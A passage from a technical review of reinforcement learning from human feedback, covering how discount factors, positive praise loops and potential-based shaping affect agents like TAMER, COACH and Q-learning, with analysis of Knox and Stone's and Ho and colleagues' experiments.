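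These values give the learner little foresight in all but short tasks. In the far cell of the twenty-cell corridor, a learner with γ = 0.9 that receives perfect reward feedback values a step towards the goal 0.27 higher than a bump against the wall. With γ = 0.75 the margin is about 0.015, and with γ = 0.7 it is less than 0.005. At 0.7, if a trainer gave the bump −0.99 instead of −1, the agent would stay at the wall permanently. People do not score that precisely, so for tasks of this length the trainers of such agents had to do most of the looking ahead themselves.

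In principle, instructions could fix a mismatch by telling people which kind of score the algorithm needs. Knox and Stone acknowledge that trainers adapt to the agent, but they think designers should choose a discount factor that suits how people already give feedback. They suspect that some algorithms may be incompatible with human training even after instruction and practice.

### Three learners and three kinds of feedback in simulation

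Two studies used simulated trainers to test how well the feedback suited the learner. These trainers follow a formula without error or fatigue, so the studies show how each learner responds to the feedback, but not whether a person could give it.

MacGlashan and colleagues used a grid of 8 by 5 cells. The agent starts in one corner and must reach the next corner along the same edge, which is worth +5. The six cells between them along that edge cost −1 each, so the best route makes a detour through the next row and takes nine steps. The simulated trainer gave one of three kinds of feedback:

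- Task feedback was +5 for the goal, −1 for a cell to avoid and 0 for anything else. This is reward feedback.
- Action feedback kept the +5 and the −1 but added +1 for any move that matched an optimal policy. It is a form of correctness feedback with some task reward mixed in.
- Improvement feedback was the advantage of the action under the learner's current policy, computed from the task rewards.

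The learners were Q-learning with γ = 0.99, a simplified TAMER that took a random action a fifth of the time, and COACH with its trace decay λ set to 0. Each of the nine pairings ran 99 times, and an episode stopped after 1,000 steps if the agent had not found the goal. MacGlashan and colleagues reported the median number of steps to the goal.

Shah and colleagues used a 10 by 10 grid and plotted the average reward. They ran each pairing only 10 times, for 150 episodes with the same 1,000-step limit. Their correctness feedback was 1 or 0. They tested the original 2008 version of TAMER and used E-COACH in place of COACH.

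| Feedback | Learner | MacGlashan and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Q-learning | Learns fastest | Learns |
| Reward | TAMER | Can fail to learn | Does poorly |
| Reward | COACH or E-COACH | Poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 | Learns |
| Correctness | Q-learning | Fails | Learns |
| Correctness | TAMER | Learns, slightly ahead of COACH | Learns |
| Correctness | COACH or E-COACH | Learns | Learns |
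| Advantage | Q-learning | Mostly flounders; 14% of runs still fail after 100 episodes | Appears to learn |
| Advantage | TAMER | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improve | Has difficulty |
| Advantage | COACH or E-COACH | Learns best | Learns |

The results for reward feedback match the corridor example. In most cells of MacGlashan and colleagues' grid, several moves all earn 0, so TAMER has no reason to choose between them. COACH has the same problem when λ is 0, because each score then affects only the latest action. In a follow-up run with λ = 0.9, scores also affected earlier actions, and COACH settled into reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning. COACH can therefore be a one-step learner or a longer-sighted one, depending on λ. E-COACH did not have the one-step learner's problem in Shah and colleagues' grid, because its trace never fades.

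The two studies contradict each other on correctness feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues found that Q-learning fails, even with the +5 at the goal, because it learns cycles of rewarded moves and avoids ending the trial. Shah and colleagues found that Q-learning succeeds, and argue that it must. An agent that always matches the trainer's target policy collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, and every wrong move removes a term, so no other behaviour can earn more. Their sum has infinitely many terms, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues' trials ended at the goal. The next section examines the effect of this difference.

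The studies also differ on advantage feedback, though less sharply. Shah and colleagues do not claim a proof for Q-learning here. They leave open whether the feedback and the agent's policy, which depend on each other, always converge. They conjecture that gradually lowering the learning rate would help. All ten of their runs appeared to succeed, but this is weak evidence against the 14 per cent failure rate in the earlier study. If runs in their grid failed at the same rate, ten runs would still show no failures about a fifth of the time.

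Shah and colleagues cite MacGlashan and colleagues as finding that TAMER does well with advantage feedback. This is true of the median run, which roughly caught up with COACH after about ten episodes, but 29 per cent of runs timed out in all 100 episodes. Part of the reason may be that advantage is defined as zero for any action the agent always takes in a given state. A trainer who gives perfect advantage feedback therefore can't penalise that action, however bad it is, and can only praise a better one if the agent happens to try it. COACH's policy stays partly random, so it keeps trying other actions and learning from the difference in feedback.

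Neither study is a neutral comparison. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH for advantage feedback and gave it the advantage under its actual policy, which a person could only estimate by watching. They tried a few settings for Q-learning and kept the best. Their simplified TAMER, as they describe it, adds each new score to the old estimate without first subtracting the prediction, so its estimates can keep growing where the original's would level off. These details could change the ranking of two learners that both succeed. They are less likely to explain why TAMER did badly with reward feedback in both studies, since the studies used different versions of TAMER and different grids. That result is also what one would expect from a learner with γ = 0.

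### Learning a route without learning the goal

Even if one-step learning works whenever the trainer looks ahead, using it everywhere would require the micromanagement already mentioned, which grows with the size of the task. A grid of 30 cells with four moves each has 120 combinations of cell and move, and the agent needs feedback, or a good guess from nearby cells, in any cell it might reach.

A one-step learner also has no representation of the task's goal, because it models only how the trainer judges each move. Knox and Stone tested whether agents that look further ahead learn more than these judgments. They used a 30-cell grid in which the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves, and recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Their agents, called VI-TAMER, fit the same kind of model of the trainer's feedback as TAMER, but then use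 it to plan ahead, with a map of the grid and a discount factor set by the experimenter. The task was continuing, so an agent that reached the goal went back to the start and carried on.

Knox and Stone tested only the agents that had reached the goal five times within 300 steps of training, and ran both tests without a trainer. In the first test, they started each agent from each of ten cells off the shortest route. Agents with higher discount factors reached the goal more often, and 18 of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99 reached it from all ten cells. In the second test, they blocked the usual route two cells before the goal and gave each agent 100 steps to find another way. Nine of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99 succeeded, as did one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1, a setting that makes little sense in a task that never ends. No agent trained at γ below 0.9 succeeded.

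We would expect this from discounting. A reward of 10 for the last of 19 moves adds 8.3 to the value of the first move when γ is 0.99, 1.5 when it is 0.9, and less than 0.02 when it is 0.7. An agent that gives the goal almost no weight at the start of the route can only follow the trainer's judgment of each step, so it has nothing to guide it when one of those steps becomes impossible.

Knox and Stone acknowledge a weakness in the first test. Agents with different discount factors may have visited the ten test cells to different extents during training, so some may have received more feedback there than others. Even at γ = 0.99, about half the agents could not get around the obstacle. The trainers were free to score as they liked, and several said they rewarded moves they agreed with and punished the rest. Such scores mark a route, and a learner with a long horizon cannot recover a goal from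 them if the trainer never singled it out.

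## Loops of praise that keep the agent from finishing

A trainer who rewards good moves and punishes bad ones can give a long-horizon learner a reason never to reach the goal. The agent can retrace part of the route and collect the same praise again. If the praise outweighs the punishment for going back, the agent gains from every round trip and can repeat it until the episode ends. This is a positive loop, a sequence of actions that returns to its starting state with a net gain in feedback. Knox and Stone call it a positive circuit, and MacGlashan and colleagues call it a positive reward cycle.

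### When circling beats finishing

Suppose the trainer in the two-cell corridor gives +1 for every move to the right, including the step into the goal, and −0.5 for every move to the left. These look like reasonable scores, since the right move always earns more than the wrong one. An agent that starts in A and goes straight to the goal collects

finishing = 1 + γ

An agent that goes right to B, back to A, right to B again and so on forever collects 1, −0.5, 1, −0.5 and so on. Each round trip is worth 1 − 0.5γ when it begins, and the next one begins two steps later, so the total is

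circling = (1 − 0.5γ) / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 1.99 and circling about 25.4. With γ = 0.7, finishing is worth 1.7 and circling about 1.3. Circling is worth more once γ exceeds about 0.82, the point where γ² + γ = 1.5. A one-step learner with the same scores goes straight to the goal.

The long-horizon learner goes wrong in B. Stepping into the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. Turning back earns −0.5 but leads to A, where circling is worth 25.4, so turning back is worth 24.6 in all. The trainer could try to fix this by giving a higher score when the agent reaches the goal, but the score for that one step would have to exceed 24.6. With Knox and Stone's two keys, the trainer would have to press 25 times in quick succession. With γ = 0.999 it would take about 250 presses, and with γ = 1 no score would be large enough.

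Punishing the wrong move more heavily works better:

| Score for a wrong move | Circling wins when γ is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 |
| −0.25 | 0.72 |
| −0.5 | 0.82 |
| −1 | never |

If the trainer gives −1 for each step back, it cancels the praise for the step forward, and the loop yields no net reward. The trainer must therefore make the penalty for undoing progress at least as large as the reward for making it, in every loop the agent could find.

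### Adding a constant to every score

A trainer can also create positive loops just by being generous. Take the original task rewards in the corridor, −1 for an ordinary step and +10 for the step into the goal, with γ = 0.9. If the trainer adds a constant c to every score, an agent in B can finish for 10 + c, or wander forever for

(c − 1) / (1 − 0.9) = 10c − 10

When c is 2, finishing is worth 12 and wandering 10, so the agent still finishes. When c is 3, finishing is worth 13 and wandering 20, so the agent never goes to the goal. With a higher discount factor, a smaller c is enough to keep the agent from finishing. At γ = 0.99, a c of 2 makes wandering worth 100, compared with 12 for finishing.

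In an episodic task, the agent collects any constant c added to the reward at every step, so a positive constant makes longer episodes worth more. A negative constant encourages the agent to end the episode quickly, by whatever means. In a continuing task, the constant raises or lowers every policy's return by the same amount, c / (1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Reward feedback therefore needs a meaningful zero in a task that ends. A trainer who uses +1 to mean "carry on" and +3 to mean "well done" has in effect moved the zero to +1.

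### Testing the proof that correctness feedback is safe

Correctness feedback (the first row of the table above) is 1 for the right move and 0 for a wrong one. It has the lowest threshold of the four, yet Shah and colleagues argue that a learner can safely maximise it.

Their argument sets up a second task with the same states and moves as the original, but with the trainer's feedback as its reward. Theorem 3 is meant to show that the best policy in this second task is the trainer's target policy, because every wrong move removes a term from the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … that the target policy earns. Theorem 2 then connects the second task to the original. If every optimal policy of the second task is also optimal in the original, a learned policy π that is close to an optimal policy of the second task satisfies

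0 ≤ V* − V^π ≤ Wδ

Both values are for the original task, measured from the start state. The number δ is an upper bound on the difference between the learned policy's action probabilities and the optimal ones, summed over the states that the optimal policy visits, with later visits discounted. W is the larger, in absolute value, of the best and worst possible values from the start state.

Theorem 3 fails if the goal ends the episode and the feedback stops there. In the corridor, the target policy's sum then has only two terms, 1 + γ, which come to 1.9 at γ = 0.9. An agent that circles collects

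1 + 0 + γ² + 0 + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²)

or about 5.3. Every wrong move does lose a term, but it also keeps the episode going, so that later moves can earn terms the target policy never reaches. The best policy for the feedback never finishes. In the original task, that policy is worth −10 from A, while the target policy is worth 8. The condition in Theorem 2 therefore does not hold, and its bound says nothing about this case.

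If E-COACH starts with a policy that chooses left or right at random, again with γ = 0.9, its first update would on average make the agent more likely to turn back in B. Stepping into the goal from B is worth 1, but turning back is worth about 1.88 because of the praise still to come in A.

Theorem 3 is correct if the trainer keeps praising the agent for staying at the goal. With feedback of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, finishing is then worth 10, much more than circling. Shah and colleagues could defend this assumption by pointing out that their formal definition of a task has no end states and that the trainer gives feedback in every state. But trainers don't usually go on praising an agent that has finished, and Shah and colleagues themselves allow an episode to stop at the goal when they prove Theorem 1.

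A simpler fix is to score a match as 0 and a mismatch as −1. The target policy then gets a total of 0, and any wrong move makes the total negative, whether or not the task ends. The new scores differ from the old ones only by a constant, so they carry the same information.

Theorem 2 has a smaller error of its own. Shah and colleagues define W at the start state but use it to limit the action values in every state, and later states can have larger values. For example, suppose a corridor of twenty cells gives a reward of 10 for the step into the goal and 0 for every other step, with γ = 0.9. Starting from the far end, the best possible value is 10 × 0.9¹⁹ = 1.35 and the worst is 0, so W is 1.35. Suppose also that the learned policy is right everywhere except in the last cell, where it always turns back. It differs from the optimal policy only in that cell, which the optimal policy reaches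 after 19 steps, so δ is 2 × 0.9¹⁹ = 0.27. The theorem would limit the loss to about 0.36, but the learned policy never reaches the goal and so loses the whole 1.35.

This error is easy to correct by defining W as the largest action value in any state, which is 10 here and gives a limit of 2.7. The loss still shrinks to zero as the learned policy approaches the optimal one. A more serious limitation is that Theorem 2 assumes E-COACH gets close to an optimal policy for the second task, whereas Theorem 1 guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point.

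### Why two studies of Q-learning disagreed

The same arithmetic explains why Q-learning failed with correctness feedback in the simulation by MacGlashan and colleagues. With their γ of 0.99, going back and forth between two cells is worth about 50 if the good move earns +1 and the return earns 0. Reaching the goal took nine steps and ended the trial, so it could earn at most 9 for correct moves and 5 for arriving. A Q-learning agent that maximises this feedback should therefore circle, as theirs did.

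Q-learning's success in Shah and colleagues' grid is harder to explain, because they do not state the discount factor, whether reaching the goal ended the episode, or which reward they plotted. If the agent could stay at the goal and keep earning 1, Theorem 3 applies and we would expect success. If reaching the goal ended the episode, success would require γ to be below about 0.62. This threshold does not depend on the size of the grid, because an agent next to the goal always has the same choice as in B, either to take 1 and stop or to turn back for more.

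It also matters which reward the graph shows. In a 1,000-step episode, an agent that goes back and forth collects about 500 points of correctness feedback, while one that walks straight to a goal in the opposite corner of a 10 by 10 grid collects 18. A high curve could therefore mean that the agent never finished if the graph shows the trainer's feedback, but it means that the agent learned the task if the graph shows the task's own reward. The two studies may not contradict each other, but the 2021 paper leaves out the information a reader would need to check this.

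### How often people create loops

Positive loops are more likely when trainers praise more than they punish, and most trainers do. Knox and Stone added up the positive and negative feedback from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in earlier experiments, 27 on Tetris and 19 on Mountain Car. The positive total was larger for 45 trainers and equal to the negative total for the other one. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment. This does not prove that loops exist, since trainers could be giving all their praise to moves that make progress.

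Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, first tested whether such feedback misleads a long-horizon learner, and their later article reports the same experiments more fully. They took the models of human feedback that TAMER had learned from the 19 Mountain Car trainers, stopped updating them, and used each one as the reward function for new agents at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Every agent trained for 4,000 episodes, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top of the hill.

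With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance over the last 500 episodes, meaning the car never reached the goal in those episodes. With γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents had still learned, since with every model they collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, even though they did the task worse. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and each kept repeating roughly the same circuit. Many agents drove well at first, for varying lengths of time, before their performance collapsed. A short experiment could therefore miss the problem, and Shah and colleagues ran theirs for only 150 episodes.

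The trainers in this test had been watching a one-step learner, and they might have scored a far-sighted agent differently if people adapt their scores to the agent they are training. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained far-sighted agents directly.

For this they used VI-TAMER, the planning version of TAMER from the blocked-path test. VI stands for value iteration: using its current model Ĥ of the trainer's feedback, the algorithm repeatedly applies

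V(s) ← maxₐ [Ĥ(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)]

to all 30 cells of the grid. It completes about 40 such sweeps in each 0.8-second time step, so the agent nearly always follows the best policy for the feedback it has received so far. If it does badly at the task, the fault lies in what it is trying to maximise and not in how well it maximises it.

Knox and Stone offered 25 per cent more pay to the half of trainers whose agents performed best. Each person trained an agent with one of five discount factors, and the session ended when the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions for errors and too little feedback, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 for each discount factor.

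Success became rarer as γ increased. Knox and Stone compared how many agents reached the goal all five times at γ = 0 and at higher values. The difference from γ = 0 was significant at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and γ = 0.9 (p = 0.0325), but not at γ = 0.7 (p = 0.44). The groups were too small to show exactly where success begins to fall, but the results fit the thresholds for the corridor.

The trainers' scores suggest that loops were the cause. At every discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal had a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any agent that did. The higher γ was, the less praise a trainer could give before the agent failed. Some trainers seem to have noticed this; one, whose agent had γ = 0.9, reported that the reward key had little effect and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." At γ = 0, every trainer gave more praise than punishment, whereas at 0.99 and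 1 most gave more punishment.

Knox and Stone also searched the 42 learned models directly for positive loops. They found at least one in 35 of the models (83 per cent), including half of those from trainers who had punished more than they praised. The seven trainers whose models had no loop had all given less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of punishment. The preview of results in the same article gives the share of models with a loop as 86.6 per cent. Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* gives it as 66.7 per cent, which elsewhere is their figure for trainers who mostly praised.

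The count shows how many agents would circle at γ = 1, where even a tiny net gain is enough. It does not show that 35 agents circled during training, and the ten with γ = 0 could not have done so for this reason. Some of the loops may also have come from the model rather than the trainer, because the model uses scores in nearby cells to guess the feedback for unscored moves. These loops still matter to a designer, since the agent acts on the model either way.

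### Sending the agent back to the start

Letting the agent keep earning reward after it reaches the goal is one way to remove its incentive to circle. Knox and Stone did this with the continuing version of the grid, where the agent, when planning, treats the feedback it receives after returning to the start as a consequence of reaching the goal.

The corridor shows why this helps. If the agent goes back to A after each success, always moving right earns 1 on every step. At γ = 0.99, that is worth 100, compared with 25.4 for circling. Even with correctness feedback of 1 and 0, going to the goal is worth 100 and circling about 50. Theorem 3 applies in this version because the sum of praise goes on forever.

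Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment as a continuing task, with 107 trainers remaining after exclusions. Agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. At discount factors up to 0.9, agents that had received more praise relative to punishment now tended to do better, as one would expect. Continuing tasks therefore let people train far-sighted agents without limiting their praise. The agents in the blocked-path test came from this experiment.

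The agent still needs a model of the environment and enough computing time to plan over all of it. MacGlashan and colleagues note the need for a model and the special treatment of endings. An agent can update every cell of a 30-cell grid 40 times per step, but most realistic tasks are too large for that.

### When the agent updates only nearby states

In a large task, most of an algorithm's computation usually goes to states near the agent. Knox and Stone imitated this with a version called aVI-TAMER, which plans by simulating 40-step paths from the agent's current position. It therefore updates nearby states many times and may never update distant ones.

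Even in a continuing task, praise can also keep the agent from reaching the goal. All values start at zero, so a familiar cell where the agent has received praise looks better than one it has never visited. Suppose a familiar cell has an estimated value of 20 and the next cell towards the goal has a value of 0. With γ = 0.99, moving on for a score of +1 appears to be worth 1, while turning back for a score of −0.5 appears to be worth −0.5 + 0.99 × 20 = 19.3. The agent turns back, so the trainer never scores its moves in the cells ahead, and the agent never learns that the estimate of 0 was wrong.

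In the continuing grid with γ = 0.99, agents that updated every cell took a median of 70 steps to first reach the goal, while agents with the local version took 250. The local version did no better in the continuing task than in the episodic one on any of Knox and Stone's three measures of overall performance. It may have been less prone to relapse in the continuing task, where four of the 11 agents that had found the shortest route later strayed from it, compared with seven of nine in the episodic task. With so few agents, this difference could be chance (p = 0.09).

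Results were more encouraging when Knox and Stone reran the Mountain Car models as a continuing task, using a learner that also favours nearby states. Performance improved at every discount factor from 0.3 up, and at γ = 0.99 the car took about 153 fewer steps per episode. The car still did much worse at high discount factors than at low ones, and average performance was best at γ = 0.7.

Starting all the values high would make unfamiliar states look attractive, but Knox and Stone warn that an agent that explores too much will ignore the trainer's feedback for long stretches and seem unable to learn. They suggest, but did not test, starting from a realistic estimate of average reward.

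### When an episode can end in failure

Another way to prevent positive loops is to give only negative feedback. No loop can then earn a net gain, and the agent loses less by finishing sooner. This works if reaching the goal is the only way to finish, but many tasks can also end in failure. A car that loses a point for every second on the road can stop losing points by crashing. Knox and Stone reject all-negative feedback for this reason, because the designer would have to know in advance that every ending is good, and the trainer could no longer decide which endings to encourage.

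To test tasks of this kind, Knox and Stone added a black pit to the grid, closer to the start than the goal was. They compared continuing and episodic versions, each with full and with local updating, at γ = 0.99. The continuing task with full updating again did best, beating the episodic version with full updating by a wide margin (p < 0.0001 for reaching the goal at least ten times). Local updating again did about equally well in continuing and episodic tasks, although they had expected the pit to widen the gap.

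In the episodic version, agents with local updating did better than those with full updating. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive loops. Improving an algorithm can therefore make the agent behave worse if the feedback it maximises does not match the task.

Based on these results, they recommend one-step learners for current applications, because large tasks make local updating hard to avoid. For research, they recommend far-sighted learners in continuing tasks, because those agents can learn something about the goal as well as the route.

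### Potential-based shaping

Programmers had run into positive loops before Knox and Stone connected them with human feedback. Bahrpeyma describes a well-known case from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated bicycle rider extra reward for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles to collect it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what kind of extra reward a programmer can add without changing which policies are best.

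Their method gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The programmer then adds to the task reward

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose A has a potential of 8, B has 10 and the goal has 0. Moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 1. Moving back from B to A adds 0.9 × 8 − 10 = −2.8, which more than takes back the bonus. Stepping from B into the goal adds −10.

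Over a whole episode, an agent that finishes receives an extra 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8. An agent that circles forever receives 1 − 0.9 × 2.8 = −1.52 from each round trip, and the discounted total over all its trips is also −8. The totals match because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves, so everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state. Every policy receives the same extra total, so the best policy stays the same. With γ = 1, the extra reward around any loop is zero.

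Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other kind of extra reward may make a poor policy look best in some task, unless the programmer can assume more about the task. Such rewards may cause no trouble in a particular task, but they come without a general guarantee.

People's feedback does not have this form. With γ = 1, a trainer who gives +1 for moving from A to B would have to give exactly −1 for moving back, and the scores along any two routes between the same cells would have to add up to the same total. Any positive loop violates this requirement, and 35 of Knox and Stone's 42 models contained one. With γ below 1, the right scores also depend on the discount factor, which trainers do not normally know. The least natural score is the one for the step into the goal, where the extra reward in the corridor is −10 even though most people would want to praise the agent.

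Even a person who could score this way would teach a long-horizon learner nothing without a task reward. If potential differences are the agent's only reward, every policy earns the same total, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. Bahrpeyma therefore limits the guarantee to signals that a designer adds to a task reward. It does not cover feedback that replaces that reward.

When these potentials are added to the corridor's own rewards, moving right earns 0 in both cells, and moving left earns −1.8 in A and −3.8 in B. These scores are an example of safe feedback, and they match the advantage scores for the trained agent in the first table of this reference. A trainer who always judged moves against the best possible behaviour would therefore create no positive loops, but could never give a positive score.

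If a programmer can supply the task reward, a person could instead rate how promising each state is and let a program calculate the differences between states. These ratings, called potentials, can change during training. Bahrpeyma cites a result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds as long as the program uses the first state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the next state's potential at the time the agent arrives. The potential at the end of an episode must also be fixed in advance, usually at zero, even if the trainer is pleased that the agent got there.

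## Whether people mean praise as reward or as a verdict

A positive loop misleads an agent only if the agent treats praise as reward to accumulate. The trainer may have meant each score as a verdict on whether the move was right or wrong, which is how it is interpreted under correctness feedback. A +1 looks the same either way, so researchers have had to study tasks where people would give different scores depending on which they meant.

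### Teaching a kitchen robot to bake

Thomaz and colleagues asked 18 people to teach Sophie, their simulated kitchen robot, to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The task had about 10,000 states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt. Trainers could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any moment by dragging the mouse up or down. They could also click on an object to attach the reward to it. The robot's Q-learning algorithm ignored which object they clicked, but the clicks showed the experimenters which object people meant the reward to be about.

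The instructions said that trainers could only give feedback and could not tell the robot what to do, but many tried to anyway. If trainers were using object rewards to comment on past actions, they would usually have rewarded the object the robot had just used, but for eight trainers fewer than half of the object rewards fit that pattern. Fifteen of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while the robot stood facing it. An empty bowl on the shelf is not progress in this recipe, so the reward could only have meant that the robot should use the bowl next. Q-learning credits a reward to the action before it, so a trainer who wanted the robot to pick up the bowl may have rewarded it for turning towards the shelf.

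On average, 69.8 per cent of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still behaving badly. This counted against Thomaz and colleagues' initial suspicion that praise was more common because the robot did more things right as it improved. Some trainers said they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Others may have given up on punishment because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to it.

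Hints about the next step and encouragement are neither task reward nor verdicts on the last move. All but one of the trainers still taught the robot to bake the cake, so the algorithm could tolerate a good deal of misuse. Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), in *Teachable robots*, then gave trainers separate outlets for some of these messages. They also made punishment visible by having the robot go back to its previous state after a negative score. According to Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, a button for encouragement led trainers to put less encouragement into their evaluations, and the robot learned better as a result.

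### A learner that collects praise and a learner that interprets it

Ho and colleagues studied the narrower question of whether people who praise a step expect the learner to want more praise or to conclude that the step was right. They described a learner of each kind to make the difference precise.

The reward-maximising learner uses the feedback f as its reward:

Q(s,a) = f + the largest achievable value of (γf′ + γ²f″ + …)

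where f′, f″ and so on are the feedback for later actions.

The action-signalling learner tries to work out the trainer's target policy, π*. It starts with a prior probability P(π*) for every policy the trainer might have in mind, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each piece of feedback:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁,a₁,π*) × P(f₂ | s₂,a₂,π*) × …

It then picks the action that is most likely to be the target action in its current state. To use the rule, it needs to know how likely each score is for right and wrong moves. Ho and colleagues let f run from −1 to 1 and used

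P(f | a is the target action) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kf))

P(f | a is not the target action) = 1 / (1 + e^(kf))

with k = 2. Dividing one by the other shows that a score of f multiplies the odds that the move was right by e^(2f). A score of +1 multiplies them by 7.4, a score of −0.5 multiplies them by 0.37, and a score of 0 leaves them alone.

In the two-cell corridor, the two learners use the same scores differently. Suppose the trainer again gives +1 for each move to the right and −0.5 for each move to the left, and the agent goes from A to B, back to A, and to B again. An action-signalling learner that began with even odds now assigns a 98 per cent probability to right being correct in A. After the single −0.5 in B, it assigns a 73 per cent probability to left being wrong there, so it goes right and reaches the goal. A reward-maximising learner with γ = 0.99 instead goes back to A so that it can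 earn another +1 for moving right.

A trainer who expects the learner to maximise reward therefore has to avoid positive loops, or remove them once the learner starts to exploit them, but one who is marking moves right or wrong has no reason to care about them. In many simpler experiments, both trainers would behave the same way. If the task is to press one lever once, for example, both would reward the press.

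### Thirty-nine people and 24 dogs

Ho and colleagues used a three-by-three grid of tiles. A cartoon dog starts in the bottom left corner and should walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, which takes four moves. The other four tiles are a garden that the dog should stay out of. Participants scored moves on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats.

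In the first experiment, 39 people scored each of the 24 possible moves once. A different dog made each move, so nobody was reacting to a dog's past behaviour. Afterwards, Ho and colleagues asked the participants whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of reward and punishment to nothing. For example, 25 of the 39 thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get two praises, and 35 thought it would accept two scoldings to get four. These answers let the researchers judge longer loops by what each participant believed a dog would find worthwhile, without assuming that one praise exactly offsets one scolding.

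By this test, 36 of the 39 participants produced at least one positive loop. The longest loop that Ho and colleagues examined takes the dog up the left side, one tile along the top, down through two garden tiles and back to the start. Its six scores added up to +1.20 on average. Ho and colleagues' first report of the experiment, in 2015, also gives 36 of 39, but as the number of participants whose scores for this particular loop had a positive total.

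Circling for a small net gain does not always yield more reward than finishing, so the 2019 analysis also computed what a reward-maximising dog would do with each person's scores. With γ = 0.99, 38 of the 39 sets of scores would lead it to return to a tile it had already visited.

The loops arose because participants praised each step along the route, and the penalty for a detour through the garden was too small to cancel that praise. A general surplus of praise, like the one Sophie's trainers showed, did not cause them, since these participants punished about as much as they praised, with an average score of −0.03 over all moves.

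The slider mixed things people use as incentives, such as shocks and biscuits, with things they use to communicate, such as scolding and praise, which might have affected the results. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new participants and two new scales. One had only physical consequences: a shock, a tap, a rub and a biscuit. The other had only words, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Loops appeared in the scores of 36 of the 40 people who used the physical scale and 35 of the 40 who used the verbal one, so people apparently use physical consequences in much the same way as praise and scolding.

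### Praise for being in a permitted place

The scores contained a pattern that neither learner model had predicted. When Ho and colleagues grouped participants by the similarity of their scores, one group of 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another group of 16 seemed to judge the tile the dog stepped onto. They rewarded a dog for stepping onto the path even if it was walking away from the house, and punished it for stepping into the garden. The other eight fell into several small groups. In the 2015 report, only one of the 39 participants scored in the way that would suit a reward-maximising learner.

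Misunderstanding the task does not fully explain why these people judged tiles, since 11 of the 16 mentioned the house when describing what the dog should learn. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or may have assumed that dogs can already tell a path from a garden.

This group's scores complicate the conclusion that people give verdicts on moves. They make it even easier to earn praise in a loop, because a dog can walk back and forth on the path and be praised in both directions. But they would also cause problems for an action-signalling learner that assumes one right move per tile. If the trainer praises going forward and going back equally from the same tile, the evidence for the two moves cancels out.

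Their scores could even be a kind of reward feedback. The instructions asked for a dog that stays on the path, so a person who scores each step only on what it seems worth in itself might reasonably call any step onto the path good, without checking what an agent would do to collect more praise. The loops are strong evidence that people do not design their scores for a reward-maximising learner, but weaker evidence about whether people look beyond the present step when they choose a score.

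### Praise that shrinks but does not vanish

Trainers might still remove the loops later by cutting back their praise once the dog knows the route. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight "game days". The dog improved on a fixed schedule regardless of their feedback, and it walked the route perfectly on days six and seven. On day eight it walked the six-step loop.

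Praise for correct steps fell over the days but stayed well above zero. The loop on the last day earned +0.67 on average, and its total was positive for 24 of the 37 trainers. The trainers believed they were teaching the dog, and they followed its progress closely. Their daily ratings of its ability correlated with the probability that it would choose the right move at 0.95 on average.

In a longer version with 41 people, the dog walked the route perfectly for seven days in a row before it walked the loop. The loop now earned only +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero, while correct steps before the final one still earned about 0.43. This result is less damaging to the reward reading than the earlier ones, because an average trainer's scores no longer gave this loop a clearly positive total. But this came only after seven perfect days, and a real reward-maximising dog would have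 found the loop long before then.

### Six learners and 540 trainers

The dogs described so far did not learn from their trainers. In three further experiments, with 180 people in each, Ho and colleagues let participants train working algorithms. Each person trained one of six learners for ten days, and a day ended when the learner reached the goal or had taken ten steps.

Four of the learners maximised reward. Two of these used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error where each move leads. The other two had the map and could plan a route to the most feedback. One learner of each type started with neutral reward estimates, and the other started with optimistic ones, which made it more likely to try unfamiliar moves.

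The remaining two learners were action-signalling. One gave equal prior probability to all 2,592 ways of assigning one move to each tile outside the house. The other considered only the 398 policies that would be best if each tile were worth −1, 0 or +1.

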